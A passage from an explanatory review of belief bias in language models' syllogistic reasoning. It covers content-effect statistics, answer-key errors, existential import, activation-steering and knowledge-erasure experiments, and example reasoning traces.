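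4. Multiplying these gives an expected gap of 200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN)).
5. All four gaps in the formula have this expected size, so their average does too.

The result is

expected CE ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

The English test had about 48 arguments per cell. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the formula gives 200 × √(0.0196/150.8), or about 2.3 points. That alone cuts the competition score to less than half of a perfect model's. The approximation becomes unreliable when accuracy is very close to 100%, because a cell may then contain no errors.

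The team also simulated unbiased models with accuracies between 50% and 100% on the test set and compared them with the real entries. Only four submissions had a larger content effect than 95% of comparable simulated models. The rest could still have had a mild bias, which a test with 48 arguments per cell would miss. The four may not have been biased towards belief, because a tendency to favour "valid" or "invalid" could also have produced their results. Many entries also weren't language models working alone.

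The same formula helps interpret other teams' results. The last column of the table gives the content effect that an unbiased model of the same accuracy would show.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Items per cell | Measured CE | Expected CE if unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4 | 48 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on placeholders | 96.3 | 48 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning prompt | 88.0 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
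| Llama 4 Scout, reasoning prompt | 85.0 | 50 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 84.2 | 125 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning prompt | 75.5 | 50 | 19.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning prompt | 65.5 | 50 | 31.1 | 7.6 |

Muhamad and colleagues reported the Gemini result, and Li and colleagues reported the one for the trained Qwen2.5-7B. The four results with 50 items per cell come from Akinfaderin and Diallo's prompts without worked examples.

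For the first four systems in the table, the measured content effect is about what chance would produce, or lower, so it is not evidence of residual bias. The effects for the last three are well above chance. For the two GPT-OSS models, part of the excess may come from the scoring, which counted unreadable answers as "invalid".

The Charles University team tested Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, on the first 500 training arguments. The team prompted it to judge validity regardless of plausibility and to write its reasoning before the verdict. Its content effect was 14.7 (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.3), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report this run's accuracy for each combination of validity and plausibility, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from belief and how much from favouring one verdict.

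The result is also much worse than the 97.9% that Bertolazzi and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B, even allowing for the missing verdicts. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. The competition's sentences are also harder to read, and its answer key has errors.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous sentences

The Charles University team's own system used the same small model only to translate each sentence into a logical formula. A theorem prover called Prover9 then decided whether the conclusion followed. On the 500 training arguments, this system reached 95.8% with a content effect of 2.3, close to the chance level of 2.0.

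The team then went through the system's 21 errors. In ten of them, the system was right and the label was wrong. One item had the premises that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion that all birds are flightless. This conclusion follows from the premises, but the item was labeled "invalid". Nine more errors came from ambiguities, and only two were clear mistakes. The team found no wrong labels in the test set, where six of the system's ten errors came from ambiguities and four were clear mistakes.

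A wrong label of this kind can make a good reasoner look biased. The argument about flightless birds is valid and has an unbelievable conclusion, but the answer key labels it invalid. The key therefore marks a model correct if it rejects the argument because of belief, and wrong if it follows the logic.

However, Qwen3 4B Thinking made about 79 errors on the 500 arguments, so the ten wrong labels can't account for most of them. Even if all ten fell in one cell, they would lower the accuracy there by 8 points and add at most 4 points to the content effect.

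The wrong labels may matter more for Akinfaderin and Diallo, who worked with the same training set. Their majority vote over five combinations of model and prompt got 96% of the valid arguments right but 91% of the invalid ones. Within each group, believability changed accuracy by less than two points. If the ten wrong labels all marked valid arguments as invalid, about 4% of the supposedly invalid arguments in that part of the data were really valid, which would nearly explain the gap between the valid and invalid groups.

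In six of the nine ambiguous training items, the answer depends on how a quantifier is read, and five of these six have a premise beginning "It is not true that any". In one of the five, the premises are "It is not true that any flower is a plant" and that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion is that some roses are not plants. Under the answer key's reading, the first premise means that no flower is a plant, so the argument is valid as long as there are roses. Under the system's reading, it means that not every flower is a plant, so the argument is invalid because the roses could all be among the flowers that are plants. Both readings are defensible, and neither depends on whether roses are actually plants.

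Other models make similar mistakes. Muhamad and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected two valid English arguments because it had trouble with phrases such as "a number of". In Spanish, it took a phrase meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" to mean that no key is an object. Jiang (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, tested models on inferences from a single statement, such as from "no A are B" to "no B are A", and found that even the best models handled quantifiers and negation inconsistently. A model that misreads a premise can reason correctly from its misreading and still give the wrong verdict. If unusual wording is more common in one cell than another, such errors will look like a content effect.

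### When a category might be empty

Another source of apparent bias is a disagreement about logic itself. Consider this argument:

> All unicorns are horses.
> All unicorns are horned animals.
> Therefore some horned animals are horses.

The argument is valid in traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle and assumes that every category named has at least one member. This assumption is called existential import. Under it, "All unicorns are horses" implies that there are unicorns, and any unicorn is both a horned animal and a horse.

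In modern logic, "all unicorns are horses" doesn't imply that unicorns exist. It means only that nothing is a unicorn without being a horse, which is true if there are no unicorns. Both premises can then be true in a world without horned horses. The conclusion requires at least one horned horse, so the argument is invalid.

The choice affects 9 of the 24 valid forms of traditional logic. The competition follows the traditional rule. Akinfaderin and Diallo found seven training arguments of one form that is valid only under that rule, all labelled valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the English test by looking up each argument's form in the list of 24, so the test labels follow the traditional rule too.

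Bertolazzi and colleagues also assume that no category is empty, but they don't say so in any of their prompts to the models. Without this assumption, 5 of the 27 premise pairs that have a valid conclusion would no longer have one. Each pair has six test items, so at least 30 of the 162 valid arguments depend on the assumption. The number is higher if some of the other pairs came with a weak conclusion, such as "some A are C" where "all A are C" also follows.

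A model that applies modern logic will reject these arguments and be marked wrong. Reasoning may make this more likely. Zang and Ding (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used existential import to test which logic a model follows, and found that larger models lean more towards modern logic. Letting a model think before answering had the same effect, and was more efficient than adding parameters.

A general preference for modern logic can't explain why Qwen3-32B rejected 11 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. If the arguments that need the assumption are spread evenly, about 16 of them have unbelievable conclusions and about 14 have believable ones. A model that consistently followed modern logic would reject both groups, but Qwen3-32B rejected only one valid argument with a believable conclusion.

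But a model might raise the objection only when the premises are absurd. The sample item about canines shows how:

1. The premises are that all canines are cats and that all canines are dogs.
2. If there is a canine, it is both a cat and a dog.
3. As everyone knows, nothing is both a cat and a dog.
4. So the premises can be true only if there are no canines.
5. If there are no canines, the premises give no reason to think that some dogs are cats, so the argument is invalid.

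Step 3 brings in outside knowledge, which the task doesn't allow. The rest is sound in modern logic. In the matching sample item with a believable conclusion, the premises are that all labradors are canines and all labradors are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are canines. Those premises don't conflict with outside knowledge, so the model has no reason to check whether labradors exist.

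This objection would count as belief bias on the content effect measure, and in a sense it is, because the verdict depends on what the model knows about cats and dogs. But it is a different mistake from rejecting the argument just because dogs aren't cats. The published tables don't say which of the 87 arguments Qwen3-32B got wrong, so we can't use them to tell the two mistakes apart. The objection would be a good explanation if most of the model's 11 errors were on arguments that need existential import, but not if they were spread over all the valid forms.

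The assumption can also make a correct answer look like bias. Muhamad and colleagues give one of Gemini 3 Flash's errors as an example of plausibility bias. The premises are that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, and the conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. The model answered "valid", but the answer key marks the argument "invalid". Yet if there are bikes, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Muhamad and colleagues note that the conclusion would need existential import, which the competition grants elsewhere.

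The key instead rejects the argument because of its structure. In a proper syllogism, the conclusion links two categories through a third that appears only in the premises. Here, bikes appear in all three sentences and cars aren't in the conclusion. The other three of the Charles University team's nine ambiguous training items were like this, logically valid but rejected because they lacked the proper structure. Accepting such an argument breaks a rule about what counts as a syllogism, but it isn't a sign that the model confuses truth with validity.

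Even programs built for the task can get existential import wrong. Akinfaderin and Diallo set up Z3 to assume that the subject of every "all" or "no" statement exists. In one case, Z3 wrongly rejected the argument that all roses are flowers and no flowers are trees, so some trees are not roses. The researchers say the extraction misread the second premise. But even with a perfect extraction, Z3 would assume only that roses and flowers exist. If there were no trees, the premises could still be true and the conclusion would be false, so Z3 would reject the argument anyway.

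The Charles University team ran into a related problem when it gave Qwen3 4B Thinking logical formulas to judge instead of sentences. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.2%, and the content effect rose from 14.7 to 20.2. In standard notation, a formula for "all A are B" doesn't imply that any A exists, and the prompt didn't mention the assumption that one does. A model that read the formulas correctly could therefore have been marked wrong on every argument that needed this assumption, unless the premises separately stated that the categories had members.

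To find the cause of Qwen3-32B's errors, researchers could rerun the 87 arguments with a sentence added to the prompt saying that every category has at least one member. Errors due to empty categories should then disappear, while errors due to disbelief in the conclusion should remain.

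## How belief and reasoning compete inside the model

Written reasoning could reduce belief bias in two ways. It might weaken the connection inside the model between judging a conclusion true and judging an argument valid. Or it might leave that connection unchanged and give the model something better to base its verdict on. Both could produce the same answers, so to tell them apart, researchers have measured and altered the numbers that models compute while producing an answer.

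### Concepts as directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen2.5-32B. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. An activation defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and many concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the point one way along one of these directions makes the model treat a statement as true, and moving it the other way makes the model treat it as false.

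Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a validity direction in the same ten models whose verdicts they had scored:

1. They gave a model the syllogisms and recorded its activation at the last token before the verdict.
2. They averaged the activations for the arguments that the model called valid, and separately for those it called invalid.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first, so v = mean(valid) − mean(invalid).
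4. They added v to the activation when the model was about to answer "invalid", subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid", and counted how many verdicts flipped.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for "valid" verdicts and (1, 0) for "invalid" ones. Then v is (2, 1). An activation of (1.2, 0.1) is close to the "invalid" average, and adding v moves it to (3.2, 1.1), close to the "valid" average.

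The researchers grouped the arguments by the model's verdicts, not by the correct answers, to find what the model treats as valid. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, from 1,056 single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" that the model judged true or false.

Adding or subtracting a vector in the late layers flipped nearly every verdict on that vector's own task, while doing so in the early layers flipped almost none. The intervention worked equally well with and without written reasoning.

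### Validity and plausibility overlap

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the paper examines most closely, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of 50 to 61 degrees.

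For comparison, the researchers found directions for two other yes-or-no distinctions: whether a word is more general or more specific than another, using the same ten sets of words as the syllogisms, and whether a request is harmful or harmless. One direction's similarity to the validity direction was 0.10 to 0.13, and the other's was −0.12 to −0.17. Shared vocabulary or a shared question format therefore can't explain the overlap between validity and plausibility.

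The overlap also affects verdicts. Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged an argument could flip its verdict on validity, and adding the validity vector could flip its verdict on whether a statement was true. In nine of the ten models, this cross-steering flipped more than 75% of verdicts in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about 50% at most.

This may work because the two vectors point partly in the same direction. If they are equally long and their similarity is 0.55, adding the plausibility vector also moves the activation along the validity direction by 55% of the vector's length. That moves an average "invalid" activation just past the midpoint between the "invalid" and "valid" averages.

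Some of the overlap between how a model represents validity and truth may be harmless. A valid argument's conclusion is true if its premises are, so a model could reasonably represent validity as a kind of truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that supporting or contradicting premises shift a sentence's position along a model's truth direction. Irrelevant text also shifted it, which is an error. On this reading, the bias arises because the model's knowledge of the world and the premises both move the activation along the same direction.

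The models with more overlap did tend to be more biased. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt wording, the predicted content effect is

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only)

An increase of 0.1 in similarity goes with an increase of about 0.056 in CE. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its size is uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient is 0.100 to 1.014. The 57 combinations also come from only ten models in three families.

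### Less bias with the same overlap

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the similarity between models' internal representations of validity and plausibility did not differ significantly between prompts with and without written reasoning (p = 0.625), although the content effect (CE) fell sharply with reasoning. If written reasoning worked by separating validity from plausibility, the similarity should have fallen too.

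The non-significant result doesn't rule out a change in similarity, but a small change couldn't explain the fall in bias. To lower CE by 0.188 on its own, similarity would have to drop by 0.188 / 0.557 = 0.34, more than half its value in the two main models. Even with the coefficient at the top of its confidence interval, similarity would have to drop by 0.19. At a constant similarity of 0.55, the regression predicts a CE of 0.23 for direct answers and 0.05 after reasoning, the same as the averages for the ten models.

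Written reasoning may reduce the effect of belief by moving arguments away from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" in the model's activations. In three-dimensional plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations, many of the arguments that the model had judged directly lay close to this boundary. After written reasoning, the two groups were tighter and farther from it. A small push from belief can change the model's verdict only on arguments near the boundary. This explanation is tentative because it rests on inspecting plots for one model.

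Belief can still affect the verdict after the models have reasoned in writing. Cross-steering worked even then, so a large enough push along the plausibility direction could overturn a verdict they had already worked out.

### Removing the bias without reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from direct answers. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one layer, aiming to push the model towards the activity specific to judging validity. The table compares the result for Qwen2.5-32B with the effect of step-by-step prompting.

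| Qwen2.5-32B | CE | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.348 | 81.6 |
| Direct answer with the added vector | 0.072 | 82.2 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 0.095 | 94.6 |

The vector reduced the bias slightly more than written reasoning did, but the model still made almost as many errors as before, spread more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Written reasoning corrected most of the errors. Reducing the influence of belief was therefore not enough to make this model good at logic, so written reasoning must also help in some other way.

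In the other main result, the vector lowered CE in Qwen3-14B from 0.213 to 0.043, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The main text gives the same 96.70% for this model with step-by-step prompting, so the figure may be a copying mistake. The researchers picked the layer that gave the best results and mention no separate set of arguments for choosing it, which could make the method look better than it is.

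In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight smaller models using about 16,000 generated syllogisms. They trained simple classifiers to read validity and plausibility from the models' activations. Both were easiest to read roughly three quarters of the way through the layers, which is consistent with the other experiment, where steering worked in late layers.

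The researchers made a steering vector by taking the average activation for correct verdicts and subtracting the average for errors caused by belief. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best setting lowered the content effect from 30.8 to 14.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.5 to 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B. No setting helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers got the best result by subtracting the vector, which should have moved the model away from correct verdicts. The sign of the vector affected accuracy on valid and invalid arguments differently, so the vector may mostly have changed how readily the models answered "valid". A version that chose the sign separately for each argument also worked on models that the fixed vector had not helped.

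None of these experiments followed the model while it was reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues took measurements only at the last token before the verdict, and they leave open why written reasoning lowers the bias. What a direction represents can also change over a long text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed scripted conversations to a Gemma model and tracked its truth direction. The direction stayed reliable for general questions but could reverse for questions about the conversation's topic, so that true answers registered as false. The overlap at the end of a reasoning trace might therefore differ from the overlap in the middle.

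### Ordering problems that contradict the facts

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, compared belief and reasoning on a simpler kind of logic problem. Each problem puts 11 items in order but states only how neighbouring items compare. One of their prompts lists ten comparisons of US states by population in scrambled order, including these four:

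> Oklahoma > Alabama
> Alabama > Indiana
> Indiana > New Jersey
> New Jersey > Illinois

The model is instructed to judge whether Oklahoma > Illinois is true using only the comparisons given. According to those comparisons it is, and linking the four statements takes three inferences. In reality, Illinois has far more people than Oklahoma, and the whole list reverses the true ordering.

The experiment tested 22 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, ten of them reasoning models. It used five topics: the populations of countries, US states and cities, the areas of countries, and the body mass of animals. For each topic, the comparisons either matched the real ordering, reversed it or shuffled it.

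The design avoids several problems with the syllogism tests. Every pair of items appeared once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%. For direct answers, the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" before the model wrote anything, so no written explanation could influence the answer. To vary the amount of reasoning, they had the model write one trace of up to 1,024 tokens, cut it off at ten lengths and asked for the answer at each point.

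Direct answers were more accurate with the real ordering than with the reversed one in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and topic. Models also did worse on reversed orderings when they knew the real ordering better, as measured by questions with no comparisons in the prompt. This suggests that their knowledge interfered with their reasoning.

Even so, the models rarely ignored the comparisons and answered from knowledge alone. A model that did so would get nearly every reversed problem wrong, but accuracy seldom fell far below 50%. Most models were closer to guessing when the comparisons and the facts disagreed. Belief can have a stronger effect on direct answers to syllogisms, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B.

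Accuracy on reversed orderings rose with the reasoning budget in 98 of the 110 combinations. In 89 of them, it was at least 10 points higher at 1,024 tokens than for direct answers. Reversed problems also needed more reasoning when the two items were farther apart. The researchers estimated the budget needed to get close to a model's best accuracy. For reversed orderings, this budget was larger for the most distant pairs than for neighbours in 57 of the 66 combinations where they could estimate both, compared with only 52 of 89 for real orderings. One would expect this difference if models worked through the comparisons mainly when they couldn't answer from what they knew.

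### Disabling stored knowledge or reasoning

Russin and colleagues then tried to disable stored knowledge and step-by-step reasoning separately in Qwen3-32B. To disable the knowledge, they found the direction in the model's activations that encodes an item's real rank, such as a state's rank by population. They erased it at every mention of an item in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

For reasoning, they disabled 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They chose the heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons while the model was combining them. They replaced each head's output with its average, so that it no longer carried information about the particular problem.

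| Change to Qwen3-32B | Answers from knowledge alone | Answers after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the rank direction | Less accurate | About as accurate as before |
| Disabling the 32 heads | Little change | Less accurate |

The pattern held for all three topics: the populations of countries, cities and US states. Erasing a random direction or disabling 32 random heads had little effect. The model can evidently reason through the comparisons without its stored ranking and recall the ranking without these heads.

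Each result came from only 90 trials. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 points, so the test could have missed a modest decline in the accuracy of reasoned answers. The rank direction only partly controlled the model's answers. Reversing it made direct answers less accurate but did not make the model reverse its ranking, and writing a different ordering along it had only a slight effect.

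The researchers got clearer results in small networks they trained themselves on ordering problems. In those networks, direct answers to reversed problems fell below chance, and erasing the rank direction removed the bias. They don't report that erasing it removed the bias in Qwen3-32B. That model's stored ranking helps it answer from knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish that the rank direction causes its bias on reversed problems.

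Research on simpler conflicts between a prompt and a model's knowledge also raises doubts about whether components have fixed roles. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers. Removing memory heads moved answers towards the prompt, and removing context heads moved them towards stored knowledge. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that one component can carry both kinds of information at once. The 32 heads that mattered for comparing populations may therefore not be the ones that matter for syllogisms.

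### A model with two routes

Both sets of experiments fit an account in which written reasoning bypasses belief without erasing it. Russin and colleagues give a mathematical version of this account for ordering problems, in which a system first tries to reason out the answer and falls back on stored knowledge if it runs out of budget.

Let p be the probability that the reasoning finishes in time, and q the probability that stored knowledge gives the answer that matches the facts. If finished reasoning is always correct, then

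accuracy when the premises match the facts = p + (1 − p) × q

accuracy when the premises reverse the facts = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The gap between them, which plays the same part as the content effect, is

gap = (1 − p) × (2q − 1)

In the paper, q depends on how far apart the two items are in the ranking, because the order of items that are farther apart is easier to remember. With the paper's settings, q is about 0.84 for items three places apart.

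| Chance that reasoning finishes | Accuracy, premises match facts (%) | Accuracy, premises reverse facts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 58 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 98 | 92 | 7 |

The stored belief is equally strong in every row, so the gap shrinks only because the system relies on it less often. The same could be true of syllogisms, where the overlap between validity and plausibility does not change while the content effect falls.

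The 16% in the first row is too low for the large models, whose direct answers to reversed problems were usually much more accurate. These models may process some of the comparisons before writing anything, or the conflict may leave neither answer favored, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that belief never affects the reasoning itself. If that were true, every belief-driven error would come from missing or unfinished reasoning, and a model with enough room to finish its reasoning should have no belief bias left.

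### When belief gets into the reasoning

One trace that Russin and colleagues published contradicts this assumption. Qwen2.5-32B had to say whether New York > Alabama in the reversed ordering, where the correct answer is "false". It correctly worked out that New York > Florida > Texas and that Kansas > Oklahoma > Alabama, but then it joined the two chains with "Texas > Kansas" and answered "true". None of the comparisons supported that link. Kansas ranks above Texas in the ordering given, although Texas has more people in reality. The model had finished reasoning, but one of its steps came from outside the premises.

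A count of reasoning steps suggests that this was not an isolated lapse. On problems about people's heights with made-up rankings, Qwen2.5-32B wrote at least 90% of the needed inferences within 512 tokens, however far apart the people were in the ranking. With the reversed ordering of states, it wrote less than 90% at every distance. Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason, reached 90% on both kinds of problem. The two kinds also differ in subject matter, so the conflict with the facts may not explain Qwen2.5-32B's whole shortfall.

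Qwen3-32B failed in a different way. In one trace, it derived that Indiana > Florida, checked the derivation several times and concluded that the statement was true, which was correct under the problem's reversed ordering. But when the researchers prompted it for a final answer, it answered "false", which matches the real populations. This is a single example, and the researchers asked for the answer without first closing the model's thinking section, which may have caused the wrong answer.

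People show a similar mixture. In another experiment by Russin and colleagues, 50 people answered questions about animals' weights using statements that ranked the animals in a shuffled order. They took about 10 seconds per question, compared with 2 seconds for a group whose statements matched reality. For animals that were not neighbours in the ordering, they got 83–87% right when the correct answer agreed with the real weights and 56–61% when it didn't. The formula can explain this if many people gave up and answered from what they already knew.

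The think-aloud results from 1983 are harder to explain that way, because even students who worked forward from the premises often gave the answer that matched their beliefs. Russin and colleagues cite this study as a sign that content can interfere with the reasoning process itself. They suggest this may happen because people learn to reason from experience, and so reason less well on problems unlike those they have practised.

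Their experiments with small networks offer some support for this. When every training problem used the same ordering, the networks never learned to override that ordering through reasoning, even though nearly all the training examples included written steps. Networks trained on more varied orderings did learn to override it.

### A syllogism circuit and its limits

The studies of steering and ordering do not show how a model handles the logic of a syllogism internally. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced this in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave C a higher probability than B as the next word.

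To find the components responsible, they changed the second B to another letter, which breaks the argument. They then restored parts of the network's original activity one at a time to see which of them brought back the preference for C. The group of components they found, called a circuit, works in four stages:

1. Some heads start to repeat the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B.
2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
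3. One head in particular suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the most likely next word.

The circuit corrects a tendency to repeat text rather than applying a logical rule, and it works with any letters. The model got worse when the researchers disabled the circuit, and the circuit alone could do the task when they disabled all the other attention heads.

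They then replaced the letters with words. With true premises, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal", the circuit alone still accounted for most of the model's performance. With false ones, such as "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond", the model still needed the circuit, but the circuit alone could no longer match the full model's performance.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as contamination by heads that carry world knowledge. The result alone doesn't show that those heads push towards the believable answer. If they only interfered, disabling them should have helped, so some of them must contribute to the right answer when the content is strange.

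A second, more direct test changes the first term in the argument ("pilots" in the example), which shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond". The change had no effect on average when the terms were letters, but with real words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 0.66 in raw score, with a large spread of 1.27. The meanings of the words therefore affect a step that should depend only on the form of the argument, although the cause could be loose associations between words as well as beliefs about what is true.

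The circuit has a narrow range. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms of syllogism, and GPT-2 Medium reached 60% accuracy on only four of them. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. The researchers found compatible patterns in two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B, and a variant in two small Qwen2.5 models. In larger versions of GPT-2, more heads were involved and their roles were harder to separate.

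GPT-2 Medium wrote no reasoning in these tests, but the finding still matters for models that do, because they produce every word of their reasoning with a pass through the same kind of network. Writing out the steps breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, such as combining two comparisons already on the page. But if knowledge of the world can affect a single inference, it can affect any of these steps, as it seems to have done with Texas and Kansas.

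The two-route account is therefore probably right about the main effect of written reasoning but too simple to explain the errors that remain. Testing it on syllogisms would require erasing the plausibility direction throughout the reasoning trace, as Russin and colleagues did with the rank direction. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good candidate because, even after writing out its reasoning, it still rejected many valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Erasing the direction should correct many of those errors if belief enters through the written steps, but most should remain if they come from poor logic or from disagreement about empty categories. No published study appears to have tried this.

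## Reasoning that argues for the believable answer

When a model writes out its reasoning and still gives the believable answer, the trace may show where belief came in. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates two points at which it can, using this formula:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Here Q is the question, B is what the model believes, R is the written reasoning and A is the answer. The first factor on the right is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, and the second is the probability that it then gives this answer. B appears in both, so belief can distort the reasoning, or it can leave the reasoning intact and change the answer.

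Researchers have published very few reasoning traces in which models misjudge syllogisms. They chose these traces as illustrations, so the traces show that an error happens but not how often. Some forms of the error have no published trace, so any example of them has to be invented.

### A fact that is not among the premises

The clearest published example comes from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The argument is invalid and its conclusion is true:

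> All cows are mammals.
> Some mammals are not birds.
> Therefore no birds are cows.

To see that it is invalid, imagine a world where every cow is both a mammal and a bird, and where dogs are mammals but not birds. Both premises are true there, yet some birds are cows. The prompt told the model to ignore whether the statements were realistic. The model, which the paper doesn't name, reasoned like this:

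1. The argument is "a classic example of a valid deductive argument".
2. Cows are mammals, and some mammals are not birds.
3. A bird cannot be a cow, "because a bird is not a mammal".
4. So the argument is valid.

Step 2 repeats the premises accurately, but step 3 adds a fact about real birds, that none are mammals. The argument would have been valid if this had been a premise, so the model supplied the missing premise itself. It also gave its verdict in the first sentence, before analysing anything. The paper reports that this pattern appears consistently on conflict items, but gives no count.

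An outside fact can also lead a model to reject a valid argument. If all farm animals are birds and all pigs are farm animals, it follows that all pigs are birds, but a model could write that pigs are not birds and stop there. Joishy and colleagues use "Pigs are not birds" to illustrate knowledge that interferes with reasoning, but they are not quoting a trace. Qwen2.5-32B made the same error on an ordering problem, in the trace where it wrote "Texas > Kansas" without support from the premises.

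Joishy and colleagues found little sign that longer arguments show more belief bias, as would be expected if each written step could introduce more of it. In their propositional problems, accuracy on valid arguments was about 6 points lower when the conclusion conflicted with common knowledge, and adding steps did not widen this gap much. The gap depended far more on the rule of inference. It was small for "if p then q; p; so q" but exceeded 30 points for two rules that involve negation, one of which is "p or q; not p; so q". This is weak evidence about written reasoning, because the chat models may have given their verdicts before explaining them.

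### A premise restated too strongly

The trace about cows also fits a second explanation. The premise is that some mammals are not birds. A model that misread this as "no mammals are birds" would conclude that a bird is not a mammal, without using any zoology. The stronger statement is true, so the model's knowledge of animals would not contradict the misreading.

Ozeki and colleagues found this kind of misreading when they had models translate sentences into logic. GPT-3.5 translated a statement that a certain police officer is not a public servant as a statement that no police officer is a public servant. When it translated Japanese problems into the language of sets, it often confused "some are not" with "no", and it got only 28 of 90 problems right. GPT-4 misread "All animals are tomatoes" as saying that the set of animals and the set of tomatoes are identical.

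Belief probably did not cause these errors. Police officers are generally public servants, so the stronger sentence is further from the truth than the original. Likewise, adding that all tomatoes are animals does not make the tomato premise more believable.

Another of their examples has no believable side at all. The premises are that one friend of Taro is a friend of Paul and that none of Paul's friends are German. The model has to say whether these prove or contradict the statement that one of Taro's friends is German. They do neither, because Taro may have other friends. GPT-4 answered correctly in English, but in Japanese it answered "contradiction" twice, by different routes:

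- When it translated the sentences into the language of sets, it wrote that none of Taro's friends are German, although the premises establish this only for the friend he shares with Paul.
- When it translated them into logical notation, it correctly derived that the shared friend is not German, but then treated this as ruling out any German friend.

GPT-4 knows nothing about Taro's friends, so it must be able to make such mistakes without any pull from belief.

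### "All A are B" read backwards

Reading "all A are B" as "all B are A", an error that Ando and colleagues call illicit conversion, would make this invalid argument from *Abstract Activation Spaces* look valid:

> All flowers need water.
> Roses need water.
> Therefore roses are flowers.

A faulty chain could run as follows:

1. Roses need water.
2. Things that need water are flowers.
3. So roses are flowers, and the argument is valid.

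Poddar and colleagues give an argument of the same form, with the premises "all things with an engine need oil" and "cars need oil" and the conclusion "cars have engines". The argument becomes valid if we assume that everything that needs oil has an engine.

The added statement here is false, since cats need water but are not flowers. A model that writes step 2 therefore isn't drawing on its knowledge of the world. Belief could still have an indirect effect if the model checks its steps less carefully when they lead to a conclusion it already accepts.

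No published reasoning trace appears to show this error on a belief-bias syllogism, but it is well documented on other logic problems. In *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the errors that small models made when reasoning in ordinary language. About two thirds of the failures came from reversed rules and overlooked cases, which they counted separately from facts brought in from common sense.

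In one trace, the premises say that club members who often perform in talent shows attend school events and are very engaged with them. The model wrote that if a member called Bonnie attends and is engaged, she must perform. Nothing in common knowledge favours that answer. In another trace, Peter's pets are all monkeys or birds, and his birds can fly. The model wrote that only birds can fly among Peter's pets, which Zheng and colleagues mark as a reversal of the rule about birds. The error could come from that reversal or from the outside fact that monkeys can't fly, and the trace doesn't show which.

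Final answers are even less informative. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024) found that illicit conversion predicted 58% of one fine-tuned model's mistakes on premises with a valid conclusion, and 51% of another's. They caution that this doesn't show the models were reversing premises, because other errors can lead to the same wrong conclusion.

### Rejecting an argument because its premises are false

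Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. A model that confuses the two properties can reject a valid argument through steps that are mostly correct. Take an argument adapted from *Abstract Activation Spaces*, in which everything with fins lives in the desert, dolphins have fins, and therefore dolphins live in the desert. A model might write:

1. The first premise says that everything with fins lives in the desert.
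2. This is false, because most animals with fins live in water.
3. An argument with a false premise does not establish its conclusion.
4. So the argument is invalid.

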